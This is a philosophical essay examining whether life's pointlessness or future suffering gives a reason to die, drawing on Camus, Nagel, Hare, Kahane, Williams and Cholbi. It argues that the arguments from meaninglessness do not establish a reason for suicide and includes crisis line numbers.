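# Is the Pointlessness of Life a Reason to Die? How Future Suffering and Future Happiness Count For and Against Continuing to Live

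## The question, and the difference between starting, continuing and ending a life

Philosophers have long asked whether anything about a person's life could give her a reason to end it, and whether future happiness gives her a reason to go on. Work on the meaning of life concerns whether human existence has a purpose and what follows if it has none. A second body of work concerns what makes living or dying good or bad for the person herself, usually in terms of happiness and suffering. Albert Camus joined the two in *The Myth of Sisyphus*, where he called suicide the only truly serious philosophical problem and linked it to the absurdity of existence, though he rejected suicide and recommended living on in defiance. Leo Tolstoy came closer to the opposite conclusion. Pianalto, in *The Meaning of Life*, traces Tolstoy's suicidal despair at the height of his fame to the thought that everyone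 will eventually be dead and forgotten. Tolstoy later found a way out of this despair through religious faith.

A reader who is thinking of ending their life can reach a crisis line now: 988 in the US and Canada, 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, and local lines elsewhere.

The reasoning behind this sort of despair goes roughly as follows.

1. Life has no point.
2. So there is no reason to go on living.
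3. So there is a reason to die.

Neither step is valid as it stands.

### From "no reason to live" to "a reason to die"

Line 3 does not follow from line 2, because lacking a reason to do something is different from having a reason not to do it. A man who hums on his evening walk may have no reason to hum, but that does not give him a reason to stop.

The philosopher Steven Luper-Foy remarked that "any reason for living is an excellent reason for not dying". Kathy Behrendt starts from that line in *Reasons to Live versus Reasons not to Die* (2011) and observes that a surprising number of philosophers disagree with it. But even if Luper-Foy is right, it does not follow that someone with no reason to live has a reason to die.

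One could repair the step by adding the premise that living takes effort and brings some pain. If nothing counted in favour of going on, these burdens would still count against it. That argument is coherent, but the reason to die now comes from the burdens, and pointlessness only removes what might have outweighed them. The argument therefore depends on how heavy the burdens are and whether it is true that nothing counts in favour of going on. A reason to die can also lose to other reasons, and Kamm (2025), in *The Rationality of Suicide*, discusses how considerations of this kind might justify a choice without requiring it.

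### Three senses of "pointless"

Whether line 2 follows from line 1 depends on what "no point" means, and people use the phrase to mean at least three different things.

People who call life pointless often mean that it has no cosmic purpose, such as a role in a divine plan or significance to the universe. There is a respectable case for this, since a life of some 75 years amounts to little beside billions of years and billions of light-years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) sets out this comparison and several replies to it. Yet it is hard to see why the absence of a cosmic purpose should leave a person with no reason to go on. Camus wrote that between denying life a meaning and declaring it not worth living there is "no necessary common measure". Trisel (2007), in *Judging Life and Its Value*, quotes this line and suggests that the question of purpose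 is a narrow one about goals, whereas judging whether life is worth living means weighing everything in it, including friendship, music and adventure, which may serve no goal.

Trisel also cites interviews by the anthropologist Gordon Mathews. When Mathews asked Americans what the meaning of their life was, the question perplexed them. When he asked instead what most made their life seem worth living, they gave almost the same answers as his Japanese participants, who had spoken of family, work and leisure. The interviews suggest that people can find their lives worth living without first deciding whether the universe has a purpose, though interviews cannot settle what anyone has reason to do.

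Not every cosmic purpose would help, either. Pianalto adapts a case from Robert Nozick in which our creator made us as livestock for hyper-intelligent aliens. We would then have a cosmic purpose, but nobody would find their life improved by it. The case shows only that a purpose from outside is not enough to give a life value. Trisel's examples of friends and music are meant to show that it is not necessary either.

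Another difficulty with treating cosmic pointlessness as a reason to die is that it would apply to everyone at all times. Cholbi (2022), in *The Rationality of Suicide and the Meaningfulness of Life*, objects that on Camus's view Nelson Mandela's life was as meaningless as that of Sisyphus, the mythical figure who must push a rock uphill for ever, and a young, rested Sisyphus is no better off than an old, weary one. Cholbi finds both implications hard to believe. Dying would also fail to provide the missing purpose. David Benatar, who is deeply pessimistic about the human condition, argues in his chapter *Suicide* that suicide does not address the problem of meaninglessness at any level and often makes it worse, because it cuts off the kinds of meaning people can attain.

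A complaint related to the cosmic one is about the structure of a life, not the size of the universe. Weinberg (2021), in *Ultimate Meaning*, defines the point of an effort as a valued end outside that effort. On this view, a whole life has no point because it already includes everything the person values, which leaves no end outside it to serve. Weinberg thinks we should be very sad about this. But the argument doesn't make the efforts within a life pointless. The point of teaching a child to read, for example, is still that the child will be able to read.

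Someone may instead mean that nothing is good or bad and nothing matters. This view, evaluative nihilism, is a much stronger claim, since a person can doubt that the universe has a plan for her and still be sure that toothache is bad. On this reading, line 2 does follow from line 1, because if nothing matters, there are no reasons to do anything. Kahane argues in *If Nothing Matters* that if nihilism is true without qualification, it cannot be true that we should go on as before. The problem is with line 3, because if there are no reasons to do anything, there is no reason to die.

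The remaining sense is personal. A woman who calls her life pointless may mean that she can find nothing in her own future worth doing. Cholbi thinks this sense bears on whether to go on, because reasons of this kind are "local, personal, and temporally specific". They differ between people and change with health, relationships and circumstances. The person he describes thinks that her future will have no point so far as her own agency goes, which is different from thinking that it will be bad. It is disputed whether that could ever be reason enough to die. Her claim is about one person and one stretch of time, and she can be wrong about it.

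Much of the original inference's appeal probably comes from shifting between these senses. People cite facts about astronomy as evidence for line 1, then draw a conclusion about next year in line 2.

### Worth starting, worth continuing, good as a whole

"Is life worth living?" is ambiguous. It can be about whether a life was worth starting, that is, whether bringing it into existence was good, or at least not bad. It can be about whether the life is worth continuing, that is, whether the rest of it is better for the person than death now. Or it can be about whether the life as a whole was a good one.

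Suppose we could measure how well a life goes, counting happiness and other goods as positive and suffering and other bads as negative. Ruth's past totals −100 and her future will total +20. Clara's past totals +100 and her future will total −20.

| | Past | Future | Total if life ended now | Total if life continues | Good as a whole? | Worth continuing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | −100 | +20 | −100 | −80 | No | Yes |
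| Clara | +100 | −20 | +100 | +80 | Yes | No, if the premises hold |

Ruth has had a bad life, and nothing still to come will make it a good one. She still has this kind of reason to go on, because going on makes her life better by 20. Her past is the same either way, so it does not affect the comparison. Someone who concludes from her past misery that her life is not worth continuing has therefore answered the wrong question. Cholbi similarly argues that a person whose life has not been meaningful may still gain meaning by living on.

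Clara's verdict in the last column needs more care because it assumes that death itself scores zero, that goods and bads add up, and that the figure for the future is correct. The example gives that figure, but a real person has to estimate it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide* reports Richard Brandt's observation that depression leads people to estimate probabilities badly and to focus on present suffering rather than possible future goods.

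The assumption that value simply adds up can also be questioned. Brandt held that the choice is between longer and shorter courses of life, so there is no need to compare being alive with being dead. If value simply adds, comparing whole lives gives the same answer as looking at the future alone, because the past is the same in both lives. But many philosophers think that the pattern of a life matters in addition to its parts, for instance when earlier hardship leads to growth. Suppose that in Clara's last, painful years she atones for an old wrong, and that this adds 30 to the value of her life as a whole. Her life is then worth 110 if she continues and 100 if she dies now, although the extra years are still bad in themselves. Pattern could in principle also lower the value of a life. Kamm treats summing the future and evaluating the whole life as distinct approaches, and in cases like Clara's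 they give different answers.

When a life begins, all of it lies ahead. If the same standard applies to starting and continuing, Ruth's life was not worth starting but has become worth continuing, because the worst is over. Some philosophers think the standards themselves differ. Bayne's *In Defence of Genethical Parity* contrasts parity theorists, who set one level of well-being for both judgements, with dual-benchmark theorists, who require more well-being for a life to be worth starting than for it to be worth continuing. A parity theorist would say that a life containing +20 in all is worth starting. A dual-benchmark theorist may disagree, while accepting that someone already alive with +20 ahead of her should go on. David Heyd rejects both views and denies that coming into existence can be good or bad for the person at all.

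Benatar supports two benchmarks with an example. Most people think that living without a limb does not make a life worth ending, yet many of them think it better not to create someone who will lack a limb. Bayne, who favours parity, answers that hardly anyone thinks a person born without a limb should regret having been born. He finds a case by Saul Smilansky harder to answer. A concentration camp survivor near the end of his life feels that it was worthwhile, but also that it might have been better never to have been born and so to have been spared the suffering. Bayne doubts that the man can consistently endorse his whole life and wish it had never begun. Perhaps the survivor means that the years since the camp have been good, in which case he resembles Ruth.

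People's behaviour is a poor guide to any of these judgements. Trisel points out that someone may keep living out of fear of death, hope, or concern for those who love her, without finding her life worthwhile. Other tests are too demanding. Kurt Baier proposed that a person finds her life worth living only if she would live it over again exactly as it was, and Nietzsche imagined repeating it without end. Trisel replies that nobody judges a film by whether they would watch it an infinite number of times.

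### Prudential reasons

The verdicts on Ruth and Clara all concern what is good or bad for the women themselves. Reasons of this kind are prudential. They need not be selfish in the ordinary sense, since the company of her children may be among the best things in a woman's life. But her prudential reasons are distinct from what she owes her children. A mother who expected little good for herself could still have strong reason to live because her children depend on her.

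Prudential reasons also don't settle what is morally permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide separates whether suicide is ever permissible from whether it is ever rational or prudent, whether other people should try to prevent it, and whether the state should. It warns against assuming that an answer to one of these questions settles the others. Libertarians who defend a right to suicide, for example, need not think that anyone would be wise to use it. On the prudential side, Kamm raises the possibility that people have a prerogative not to maximise the good in their own lives. If they do, Clara could reasonably go on living even if we grant every premise against her.

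Finally, a reason in this sense is a justification, not a motive. Cholbi cites a review of the psychological literature which found that people who experience their lives as meaningful are less prone to suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and death by suicide. That finding is about what motivates people, whereas the question here is whether a lack of meaning would justify anyone in dying.

### Two asymmetries

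The sums above treated happiness and suffering as equal and opposite, so that 20 units of one cancel 20 of the other. Some philosophers think the two are asymmetric, and either give suffering more weight or count only suffering. A second asymmetry is between creating a life and ending one. Happiness may count in favour of continuing an existing life and yet give no reason to create a new one. These asymmetries are easy to confuse, because a person who says that the happiness of the unborn gives us no reason to create them can sound as if she thinks happiness does not matter.

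The main positions disagree about these asymmetries and about whether there is anything to weigh at all. If evaluative nihilism is true, there is no more reason to die than to live. Cholbi holds that having nothing to live for can count in favour of dying, apart from any suffering to come. According to the deprivation account, death is bad for a person to the extent that it deprives her of a good future, and good to the extent that it spares her a bad one. Epicureans reply that death is neither good nor bad for her, because nobody is left to experience it. Defenders of the procreation asymmetry hold that a future child's misery counts against creating it, but that its happiness does not count in favour. They can still say that happiness is a reason to stay alive. Benatar argues that no life is worth starting, though he allows that some are worth continuing. Critics of the view that only suffering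 counts argue that it leads to pro-mortalism, the view that it is better for people to cease to exist than to go on. Even if it does, pro-mortalism would not by itself imply that anyone ought to die.

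## The view that if nothing matters, nothing favours dying

If evaluative nihilism is true, there are no reasons at all, so there is no reason to die. Even suffering and despair would not provide one.

1. Suppose that nothing is good or bad, and that nobody has any reason to do, want or feel anything.
2. Death could be better than survival, or survival better than death, only if something were good or bad.
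3. So neither is better.
4. Suffering is not bad either, so the prospect of it gives nobody a reason to die.
5. And nothing calls for despair any more than it calls for cheerfulness.

Kahane draws the same conclusion. Someone who believes that nothing matters can perhaps say that life is not worth living, but she must add that it is "not worth not living" either.

Line 1 combines two claims, one of which could be true without the other. Some philosophers think that certain reasons, such as the reason to keep a promise, do not come from the value of anything. If they are right, a man who had promised to look after his brother would still have a reason to do it even if nothing were good or bad. Kahane sets such cases aside because if a reason remains, something still matters.

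Line 3 means that life and death have no value to compare, not that they are equally good. When two jobs are equally good, a slightly higher salary for one of them settles the choice. If nothing matters, a higher salary gives no reason to choose either job. So a person cannot argue that life and death are equally good and that her tiredness makes death better. If her tiredness counts against living, then something matters, and friends and music may matter too.

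None of this recommends living. The argument removes one supposed ground for dying and puts nothing in its place.

### Camus and revolt

In *The Myth Of Sisyphus And Other Essays*, Camus (1955) starts from the principle that an honest man's beliefs must determine his actions. A man who believes existence is absurd must therefore act on that belief, and Camus asks whether doing so requires him to die.

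Camus uses "the absurd" to mean the mismatch between people's unavoidable questions about what existence means and the lack of any adequate answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Camus* explains. He rejects the two obvious responses, suicide and hope, where hope means living for an afterlife. On Being's *The Absurd Courage of Choosing to Live* quotes a passage in which he draws three consequences from the absurd, his revolt, his freedom and his passion, and uses them to turn "what was an invitation to death" into "a rule of life". Revolt means continuing to confront the absurd without expecting an answer. Freedom comes from no longer organising life around eternity or a better future. Passion follows from the lack of any scale for ranking lives, so *The Myth of Sisyphus* concludes, "What counts is not the best living but the most living."

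This is not obviously an argument against suicide. Camus declares in his preface that suicide is not legitimate even for someone who does not believe in God. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he does not argue the point, and instead displays an attitude to life that would deter suicide. The best argument one can build from his materials starts from the idea that the absurd is a relation between a person who asks for meaning and a world that does not answer. Suicide removes the person, so it abolishes the problem without solving it. Someone resolved to face the absurd therefore has to stay alive.

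The weak point in Camus's argument is the resolve to face the absurd lucidly. If doing so is worthwhile, then something matters and Camus has abandoned nihilism. If it is not, there is nothing wrong with evasion. "The most living" has the same problem, since more life is an improvement only if life has some value. Camus's opening principle is also doubtful, because if nothing matters, believing so cannot require anyone to do anything, whether to die or to revolt.

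Camus noticed that people's opinions about meaning are only loosely connected to what they do. He wrote that those who say life is not worth living mostly act as if they thought it was, while people who die by suicide have often been sure that life has a meaning. He attributed the first fact to the body, since we acquire the habit of living before the habit of thinking. His book is more persuasive as a portrait of someone who accepts that the universe has no purpose and still lives eagerly than as a proof. The portrait is evidence that the belief need not lead to despair.

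### The student who read *L'Étranger*

Hare (1972), in *Nothing Matters*, describes a reader who took Camus very differently, an 18-year-old from Lausanne who came to stay with the Hares in Oxford. The boy was cheerful, sincerely religious and full of ideals. The Hares put their few French books by his bedside, including Camus's novel *L'Étranger*. After about a week, he had become convinced that nothing matters. He asked for cigarettes, though he had not smoked before, and shut himself in his room with them. He came down to meals but did not speak.

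The moral philosopher R. M. Hare responded by asking the student what the word "matters" does. In Hauskeller's (2017) reconstruction of the conversation, to say that something matters is to express concern about it, and concern always belongs to somebody. So when the student said "nothing matters", this could be true only if he was concerned about nothing. He was concerned about many things, and by Hare's account the crisis was over once he admitted this.

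Hare thought the student had misunderstood how the word "matter" works, and he explained the mistake by comparing it with "chatter". Chattering is something we can observe people doing. Because the two verbs look alike, we expect mattering to be an activity too, and when we find nothing in the world doing it, we conclude that nothing matters. Hare thought we should look at our own concerns instead.

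Hauskeller is inclined to agree that things can matter only by mattering to someone, but he doubts that this is what people deny when they say that nothing matters. Someone who says so knows she has concerns, and may be extremely concerned that nothing matters. He also points out that Hare is inconsistent with his own analysis. At the end of the essay, Hare urges readers to prize things whose "true value" is apparent only to those who have fought hard for it. If value is just value for someone, it is hard to see how it could be hidden from that person.

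Derek Parfit raised a different objection, in a remark that Kahane quotes. Hare never tried to remind the student that some things, such as suffering, do matter. Parfit believed that they matter objectively, whatever anyone's concerns are. On his view, the student understood what "matters" means but was mistaken in thinking that nothing does.

Kahane adds a third, less comforting possibility. Parfit may be right that to matter is to matter objectively, and Hare may also be right that nothing matters objectively. It would follow that nothing matters. Able philosophers have defended each of these premises, though few defend both. Kahane thinks the conclusion is fairly likely to be true, which would mean that Hare talked his guest out of a correct belief.

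Hare's cure also depended on the student still caring about things. It would not have worked on someone who cared about nothing, but on Hare's analysis, dying would not matter to such a person either.

### Nagel on smallness, death and irony

Thomas Nagel's essay "The Absurd" (1971) begins with the reasons people usually give for thinking life absurd, and argues that they are bad ones.

Nagel argues that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing about that time matters now, including the fact that our deeds will not matter then. He also questions whether being tiny and short-lived makes our lives absurd. If a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one might be infinitely absurd, and it is unclear how filling the universe would make our lives less absurd.

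A subtler argument appeals to mortality. We study to get a job, work to earn money and earn money to feed a family, but then everyone dies, so the whole sequence seems to lead nowhere. Nagel answers that chains of justification regularly end within a life. Taking aspirin for a headache is reasonable without any further purpose, and so is stopping a child from putting his hand on a hot stove. If every justification needed a further one, living longer would only lengthen a chain that could never be complete.

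Nagel nevertheless believes that life is absurd. He starts from everyday absurdity, in which aspiration and reality clash, as when a man declares his love over the telephone and finds that he has been talking to a recording. Nagel argues that a similar clash affects all of us. We can't avoid choosing and caring about things, yet we can always step back and see everything we take seriously as arbitrary or open to doubt. A mouse also strives, but it cannot step back, so its life is not absurd. Joining a revolution or serving God is no escape, since we can step back from those as well. Camus thought that life is absurd because the world does not satisfy our demand for meaning, though it might have done, whereas Nagel thinks the clash is within us.

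Nagel suggests that before considering suicide as a way out of absurdity, we should ask whether absurdity is a problem that needs a solution. He thinks it isn't, because it arises from our ability to see ourselves from outside, which is among the more interesting things about us. He adds that if nothing matters from the standpoint of eternity, then the fact that nothing matters doesn't matter either. He thinks Camus, in responding with defiance, fails to appreciate how unimportant the situation is, so he recommends living with irony "instead of heroism or despair".

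The last step has been criticised. Pomona College's *Life Is Absurd and That Is OK* (2023), a set of teaching notes on the essay, includes the natural question of how this step addresses the worry that started the discussion. Kahane objects that recommending irony is open to Nagel's own criticism of Camus, since if nothing matters there is no reason to be ironic. Nagel can partly answer this. He compares our predicament to scepticism about the external world. The sceptic cannot prove that there is a floor but walks across it anyway, with a slightly altered view of his own confidence. If irony means that altered view, it describes how people carry on after doubt and need not be advice.

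### What believing it might do

Nagel's comparison assumes that people will carry on, and Kahane disputes this. He agrees that nihilism justifies neither despair nor suicide, but he denies that believing it would leave everything as it was. His claim is about what the belief would cause, since on the nihilist's view there are no justifications.

He argues that someone who comes to believe that nothing matters must stop believing that pain is bad, that knowledge is worth having, and so on. In the same way, someone who comes to believe that there are no witches must stop believing that any particular woman is a witch. He adds the commonplace that our concerns tend to follow our beliefs about value. A keen birdwatcher who comes to believe that birdwatching is worthless, for example, will probably stop caring about it. If losing one such belief usually weakens one concern, losing all of them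 should weaken many.

Kahane expects some concerns to survive the belief that nothing matters. Aversion to pain, hunger and cold does not depend on sophisticated beliefs about value, and neither does attraction to sensory pleasure. Moral ideals, long-term plans for one's own good and the projects a person cares about most would probably fade. To show how little a person can care about, he describes neurological patients who make no plans and report neither sadness nor anxiety. Their condition results from severe brain damage, and he does not predict that an argument would put anyone in it.

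An obvious objection to Kahane's prediction is that philosophers who profess nihilism seem as motivated as everyone else. Kahane answers that most of them reject only moral values, that people can sincerely assert a doctrine without fully believing it, and that anyone who lost their motivation through believing nihilism would be unlikely to publish on it. The last point is fair, though it makes his prediction difficult to test. A more serious doubt is that caring about something may often come before judging it valuable. Few parents, for example, love a child because they first concluded that the child is valuable. If caring often comes first, more of it would survive the loss of the judgement than Kahane expects. He concedes that the correlation between the two does not by itself show which depends on the other, and relies on the assumption that our value judgements aim at objective facts.

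If he is right, the danger is in believing nihilism when it is false, because we may then stop responding to things that matter. If nihilism is true, we lose nothing by believing that things matter, since there is nothing to lose. Kahane concludes, in the style of Pascal's wager, that we have practical reasons to avoid believing nihilism even if the evidence for it is strong.

Few people can adopt a belief because holding it would benefit them, but the same asymmetry also bears on decisions, which do not require anyone to change her beliefs. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent confident that nothing matters. Nihilism does not rank her options, so her confidence in it favours neither living nor dying, and whatever reasons she has must come from her 10 per cent confidence that something matters. Kahane cites a similar argument by the philosopher Jacob Ross. This reasoning does not settle what she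 has most reason to do, but it means that becoming more confident in nihilism never strengthens the case for dying.

### Is a pointless life something to be sad about?

Weinberg is not a nihilist of this kind, because she thinks plenty matters within a life, though she finds no valued end outside the whole of it. She considers several candidates for such an end. An afterlife doesn't provide one, because it only makes the life longer, and the same question arises about the longer life. She also rejects the proposal that the point of a life is to contain the good things in it, as a cup contains coffee. A cup has a point because somebody outside it wants a drink, but nobody is outside a life in the same way to benefit from what it contains.

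She also rejects Nagel's "that doesn't matter either" as an equivocation. Someone who is sad that their life has no point can still think that some things are significant, and the lack of a point may be one of them. This seems right for that kind of complaint, because Nagel's remark applies only to someone who thinks nothing has value.

Tartaglia (2025), in *Neutral Nihilism*, defends the opposite attitude. He uses "nihilism" for the claim that human life has no cosmic purpose, which leaves ordinary values in place. He answers the charge that nihilism would remove every reason to act or carry on living by arguing that it removes only cosmic reasons. A strong swimmer who sees a child drowning still has every reason to dive in, and a man who fancies a beer has a reason to go to the pub. Calling an activity pointless is usually a criticism because the activity fails to serve some goal. If there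 is no cosmic goal, life cannot fail to serve it, so calling life pointless in this sense is not a criticism.

Tartaglia tests this with pairs of identical lives. In one pair, two great artists are alike in every physical and psychological detail, and both believe that the meaning of life is to create beauty. One lives in a universe where that is true, the other in a universe with no purpose. Tartaglia thinks the second artist has no reason to mind, because she misses out only in the trivial sense that we all miss out by not belonging to a species that lives to 150. He makes an exception for purposes that carry hidden rewards or penalties, such as heaven and hell.

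Weinberg could accept all of this and keep her conclusion, because she distinguishes a point from a cosmic purpose. In her sense, the first artist's life is pointless too, since any purpose the universe has for the paintings is not the artist's own. Weinberg and Tartaglia disagree about whether one can sensibly regret lacking something that nobody could have. Weinberg thinks so, and compares this regret to that of a man of ninety-nine who is sad that he can no longer run a fast marathon. But he knows what running one would be like and why it would be good. It is much harder to say how a life would be better if it had an end outside everything the person living it values. I think Tartaglia has the stronger argument on whether life is worse for lacking a point. People who put great effort into shaping their lives may still find the lack disappointing, and he accepts that the same neutral fact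 can affect people differently depending on what they believed before.

Suppose, though, that sadness is fitting. Weinberg denies that we should therefore kill ourselves, and mentions curiosity, commitments, loyalty to family and friends, and the enjoyment of everyday meaning as reasons to go on. One can add that a feeling may suit its object without being a reason to act. Grief suits the death of a friend, but nobody infers that the mourner has a reason to die, since her death would not bring him back. Similarly, a life lacks an external purpose whether it lasts thirty years or ninety, so ending it early would not give it one.

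Sadness also hurts, and if it were severe and lasting, it would count among the burdens of a life. But being fitting would not make it a greater burden, since an equally painful sadness based on a mistake would be just as bad for as long as it lasted.

### Agony

Line 4 of the opening argument is the hardest to believe. If nothing is bad, agony is not bad, so a man with his hand on a hot stove has no reason to move it, and nobody has a reason to pull a child's hand away. Evaluative nihilism rules out a reason to die only on grounds that also rule out every reason to relieve pain.

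A nihilist can reply that he would move his hand anyway. If Kahane is right about which aversions survive, this is true, but it is only a prediction about his behaviour, and the difficulty is about what he has reason to do. Nagel saw this in his aspirin example. We can still ask why we should care about our own comfort at all, even though we take the tablet without waiting for an answer.

Many people will take the stove as proof that nihilism is false. They are surer that agony is bad than they could be of any theory about what "matters" means, so they reject one of the premises that lead to nihilism, even if they cannot tell which. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a nihilist can reply that evolution shaped us to avoid injury, so we would find pain bad even if nothing were really bad.

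The drawback of rejecting nihilism for this reason is that the argument no longer rules out that future suffering could count in favour of death. It is still true that if nothing matters, nothing favours dying, but rejecting nihilism means accepting that something matters. Whether future suffering counts for enough depends on how much of it there will be and on what else the future holds.

No one can consistently be a nihilist about everything except pain. Kahane observes that depressed people who say that nothing matters still seem to find things bad. A woman in that state may dismiss her friendships, her work and the pleasure of a meal because nothing has value, yet still count her suffering in full. The case for dying then looks overwhelming, because she is counting only the bad. But if objective goodness is suspect, objective badness is equally so. To count the pain and ignore the meal,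 she would need a separate argument that happiness has no positive value, and evaluative nihilism cannot provide one.

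## The view that having nothing to live for can count

Someone who rejects evaluative nihilism can still call her life pointless in the personal sense. She finds nothing in the years ahead that she wants to be there for, even if she doesn't expect them to be painful. Some philosophers hold that this, unlike the lack of a cosmic purpose, affects whether she has a reason to go on living. The case that it could also give her a reason to die is separate and much weaker.

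### Williams on what keeps people going

Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from an opera by Janáček. An elixir has kept the opera's heroine, Elina Makropulos, at the age of 42 for three hundred years. She is now completely bored with life and refuses a second dose. Williams thinks the same would happen to anyone who lived long enough.

Williams starts by asking why death is a misfortune at all. A person who wants something has a reason to resist whatever would stop her getting it, and death would stop her getting a great deal. But many desires give her no reason to avoid death. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives the example of wanting to wear youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties. That desire bears on how to dress at ninety but gives nobody a reason to reach ninety. Wanting to eat whenever one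 is hungry is similar. Williams calls these desires conditional because they assume that the person will be alive, so they can't help her decide whether to go on living.

Williams argues that there must be desires of another kind. Suppose a man foresees some evil and asks himself whether to go on living. If he decides to go on, he does so because of some desire, and that desire cannot be conditional on his being alive. Williams calls this a categorical desire. Gorman's examples are wanting to care for one's child and wanting to travel the world. Roughly, categorical desires are those that complete the sentence "I want to stay alive so that I can ...".

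People can desire the same thing categorically or conditionally. One man wants to see Lisbon so much that he wants to live until he can afford the trip, while another just wants to go to Lisbon rather than Rome if he is still alive next summer. Not every categorical desire gives a reason to live. A man may want a forest to survive for centuries whether or not he is there, but this gives him a reason to live only if he can help the forest or wants to see it grow.

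For Williams, the desire that keeps someone going may be vague. Curiosity about what will happen next is enough, so no one needs a grand project. Most people have a network of projects, and when one fails, Williams says, "the mere hope of other things" may keep them going.

On this view, only categorical desires give a person reason to see death as a misfortune, so ten more happy years count in favour of living only if she now wants to be alive for them, or for something they contain. On the deprivation account, those years count whether or not she wants them now.

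### What the Makropulos case supports

In one version of the argument that Gorman sets out, a person would exhaust any categorical desire in a finite time, and there are only finitely many such desires to pursue. Someone who lived for ever would therefore run out of them, become permanently and intolerably bored, and have no reason to live. Aaron Smuts objects that people acquire new categorical desires as old ones fade, so a long life could contain an evolving series of them. Repetition is not always dull, either, since a scientist might never tire of making discoveries. Gorman concludes that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

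Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, notes that most critics have rejected Williams's argument. Even if it succeeds, it gives little reason to think that a person living an ordinary lifespan has nothing to live for. Elina Makropulos has had three centuries to use up what life can offer someone of her character, but a woman of forty who wants nothing has not worked through everything she could come to care about. Her indifference must therefore have some other cause, which may pass.

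The argument's first conclusion is also only that the immortal person would have no reason to live. To show that her life would be bad, it must appeal to her boredom. Gorman insists that this boredom is an emotional reaction to having no categorical desires, not simply the lack of them. A Sleeping Beauty who never woke would have no such desires, but it would be odd to call her bored.

### Cholbi on investing in a future

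Cholbi's chapter *The Rationality of Suicide and the Meaningfulness of Life* applies a similar idea to lives of ordinary length. Cholbi objects that Camus makes meaninglessness the same for everyone at every age, and he thinks Camus sets the standard for a meaningful life too high. It may be a kind of vanity to suppose that a human life has meaning only if it is indispensable to the history of the world. It may be enough for a person to be the right kind of protagonist in her own life.

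Cholbi also questions the ordinary description of suicide as choosing to die. Mortal beings will die whatever they choose, so the choice changes only when they die. It is therefore a choice about the future time a person would otherwise have had. He regards time as an unusual resource because every pursuit uses it, everyone uses it up at the same constant rate, and nobody can make or save it. Most people are invested in their future as the time when their plans and pleasures will happen. Cholbi describes suicide as divesting from that future, a decision that is final for mortal beings.

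He borrows an account of meaning from Cheshire Calhoun's book *Doing Valuable Time* to explain what would make a future worth investing in. Kauppinen (2019), in *Review of Doing Valuable Time by Cheshire Calhoun*, illustrates the four ways Calhoun thinks people spend time. A woman who loves surfing does it for its own sake, which Calhoun calls primary spending. Her shifts at a burger stand, which pay for the surfing, are entailed spending. Filing her taxes is spending that a norm requires, and fiddling with her phone in a waiting room is filler. On Calhoun's view, a life has meaning to the extent that the person spends her time in the primary way, on ends she judges worth valuing for their own sake.

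This standard is far easier to meet than Camus's. Someone can meet it by watching a television series, if they value doing so for its own sake. Kauppinen thinks the standard is too easy, because we can tell that Nelson Mandela's life was more meaningful than most without knowing how he divided his time. This is a good objection to the account as a way of ranking lives, but a weaker one to the account as a description of what keeps people interested in next year, because small pursuits plainly matter there.

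Calhoun uses "basal hopefulness" for a general interest in one's future that doesn't depend on hoping for anything in particular. A person can lose it if she stops believing that her choices will achieve anything, expects some overwhelming misfortune, or can't find any ends worth pursuing. Cholbi proposes that someone who has lost it may have a reason not to invest in her future, if her judgement about that future is warranted. He adds that people are remarkably resourceful at finding new ends, and cites Viktor Frankl's observation that some prisoners in Nazi camps managed to find modest future goals.

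### Are reasons of meaning separate from well-being?

Cholbi thinks that these reasons differ from reasons of happiness or well-being because the two can conflict. A person's future might be full of pleasant experiences that don't require her to exercise her agency, and so be good for her without being meaningful. A scientist, by contrast, might accept years of suffering to finish work that she values above her own comfort. She could have good reason to live through that future even if it is bad for her overall.

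The example of the scientist is the more convincing of the two. *Matters of life and death*, a set of lecture notes on the ethics of suicide, makes the same point carefully. At each hour of a painful month, a man might prefer to be unconscious for that hour, but he might still not want to be unconscious for the whole month, because he may want something that only the whole month makes possible. A project can therefore give him a reason to live even when no hour of his life is pleasant. The example of the pleasant but passive future is weaker, because people happily spend long stretches of a convalescence being read to or lying in the sun, and few would give up those weeks just because they weren't exercising their agency.

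Cholbi admits that he has no decisive argument against counting meaning as one ingredient of well-being. In *Doing Valuable Time*, a review of Calhoun's book, Tiberius (2018) sees a good deal of overlap between Calhoun's account and theories on which well-being consists in fulfilling one's values. If meaning is part of well-being, losing one's projects is one loss among others, and pleasure or friendship can make up for it. If meaning is separate, it is less clear how to weigh the two, but Cholbi's cases don't show that a lack of meaning outweighs a future that is good in other ways.

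### A reason to die, or one reason fewer to live?

If we set aside everything else about her life, a woman with no categorical desires has lost one reason for living. But as with the man who hums on his walk, lacking a reason to go on is not a reason to stop. In the passage where Williams introduces categorical desires, the man contemplating suicide faces "some predicted evil". That evil counts in favour of dying, and the categorical desire gives him a reason to live despite it. Without the evil, he would have no reason to die that the desire had to counter.

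Timmerman (2015), in *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views*, makes a related objection to the theory that death is bad because, and to the extent that, it thwarts categorical desires. He argues that this theory cannot account for cases in which it is good to prevent someone from continuing to exist. If only thwarted desires matter, death is bad when it thwarts desires and neutral when there are none to thwart, but it is never good. A defender could add that suffering makes death better in some cases, but then the suffering, not the lack of desires, would make it better.

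The language of investment makes the step look easier than it is. An investor sells shares that earn very little because she can put the money somewhere else. Nobody can do that with years of life, as Cholbi's own remarks about time imply. So only an expected loss, not a low return, would be a reason to die.

Cholbi suggests that someone with nothing to exercise her powers of choice on may feel that time is passing against her will, and so suffer a profound sense of loss which she has reason not to endure. But this reason comes from her suffering, which may pass or be relieved, and not from the mere lack of anything to live for. He also raises the possibility that unwilled passivity is a harm in itself, however it feels, in which case lacking anything to live for would count directly against a future. The example of the contented convalescent makes this doubtful, although a defender could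 say that she still has plans for when she recovers. Kamm also considers whether the absence of categorical reasons, including meaning in life, could be relevant to the choice.

The view is more plausible as an account of why people have reason to live than of why anyone might have reason to die. It explains why a woman going through a hard year may have strong reason to live through it. But the view also claims that an empty future can count in favour of death even if it contains no suffering, and this depends on the contested premise that passivity is itself a harm.

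### Desires that return and desires not yet formed

Someone who wants nothing this winter may want many things by next autumn. So it matters whether the goods in her future count only if she desires them now.

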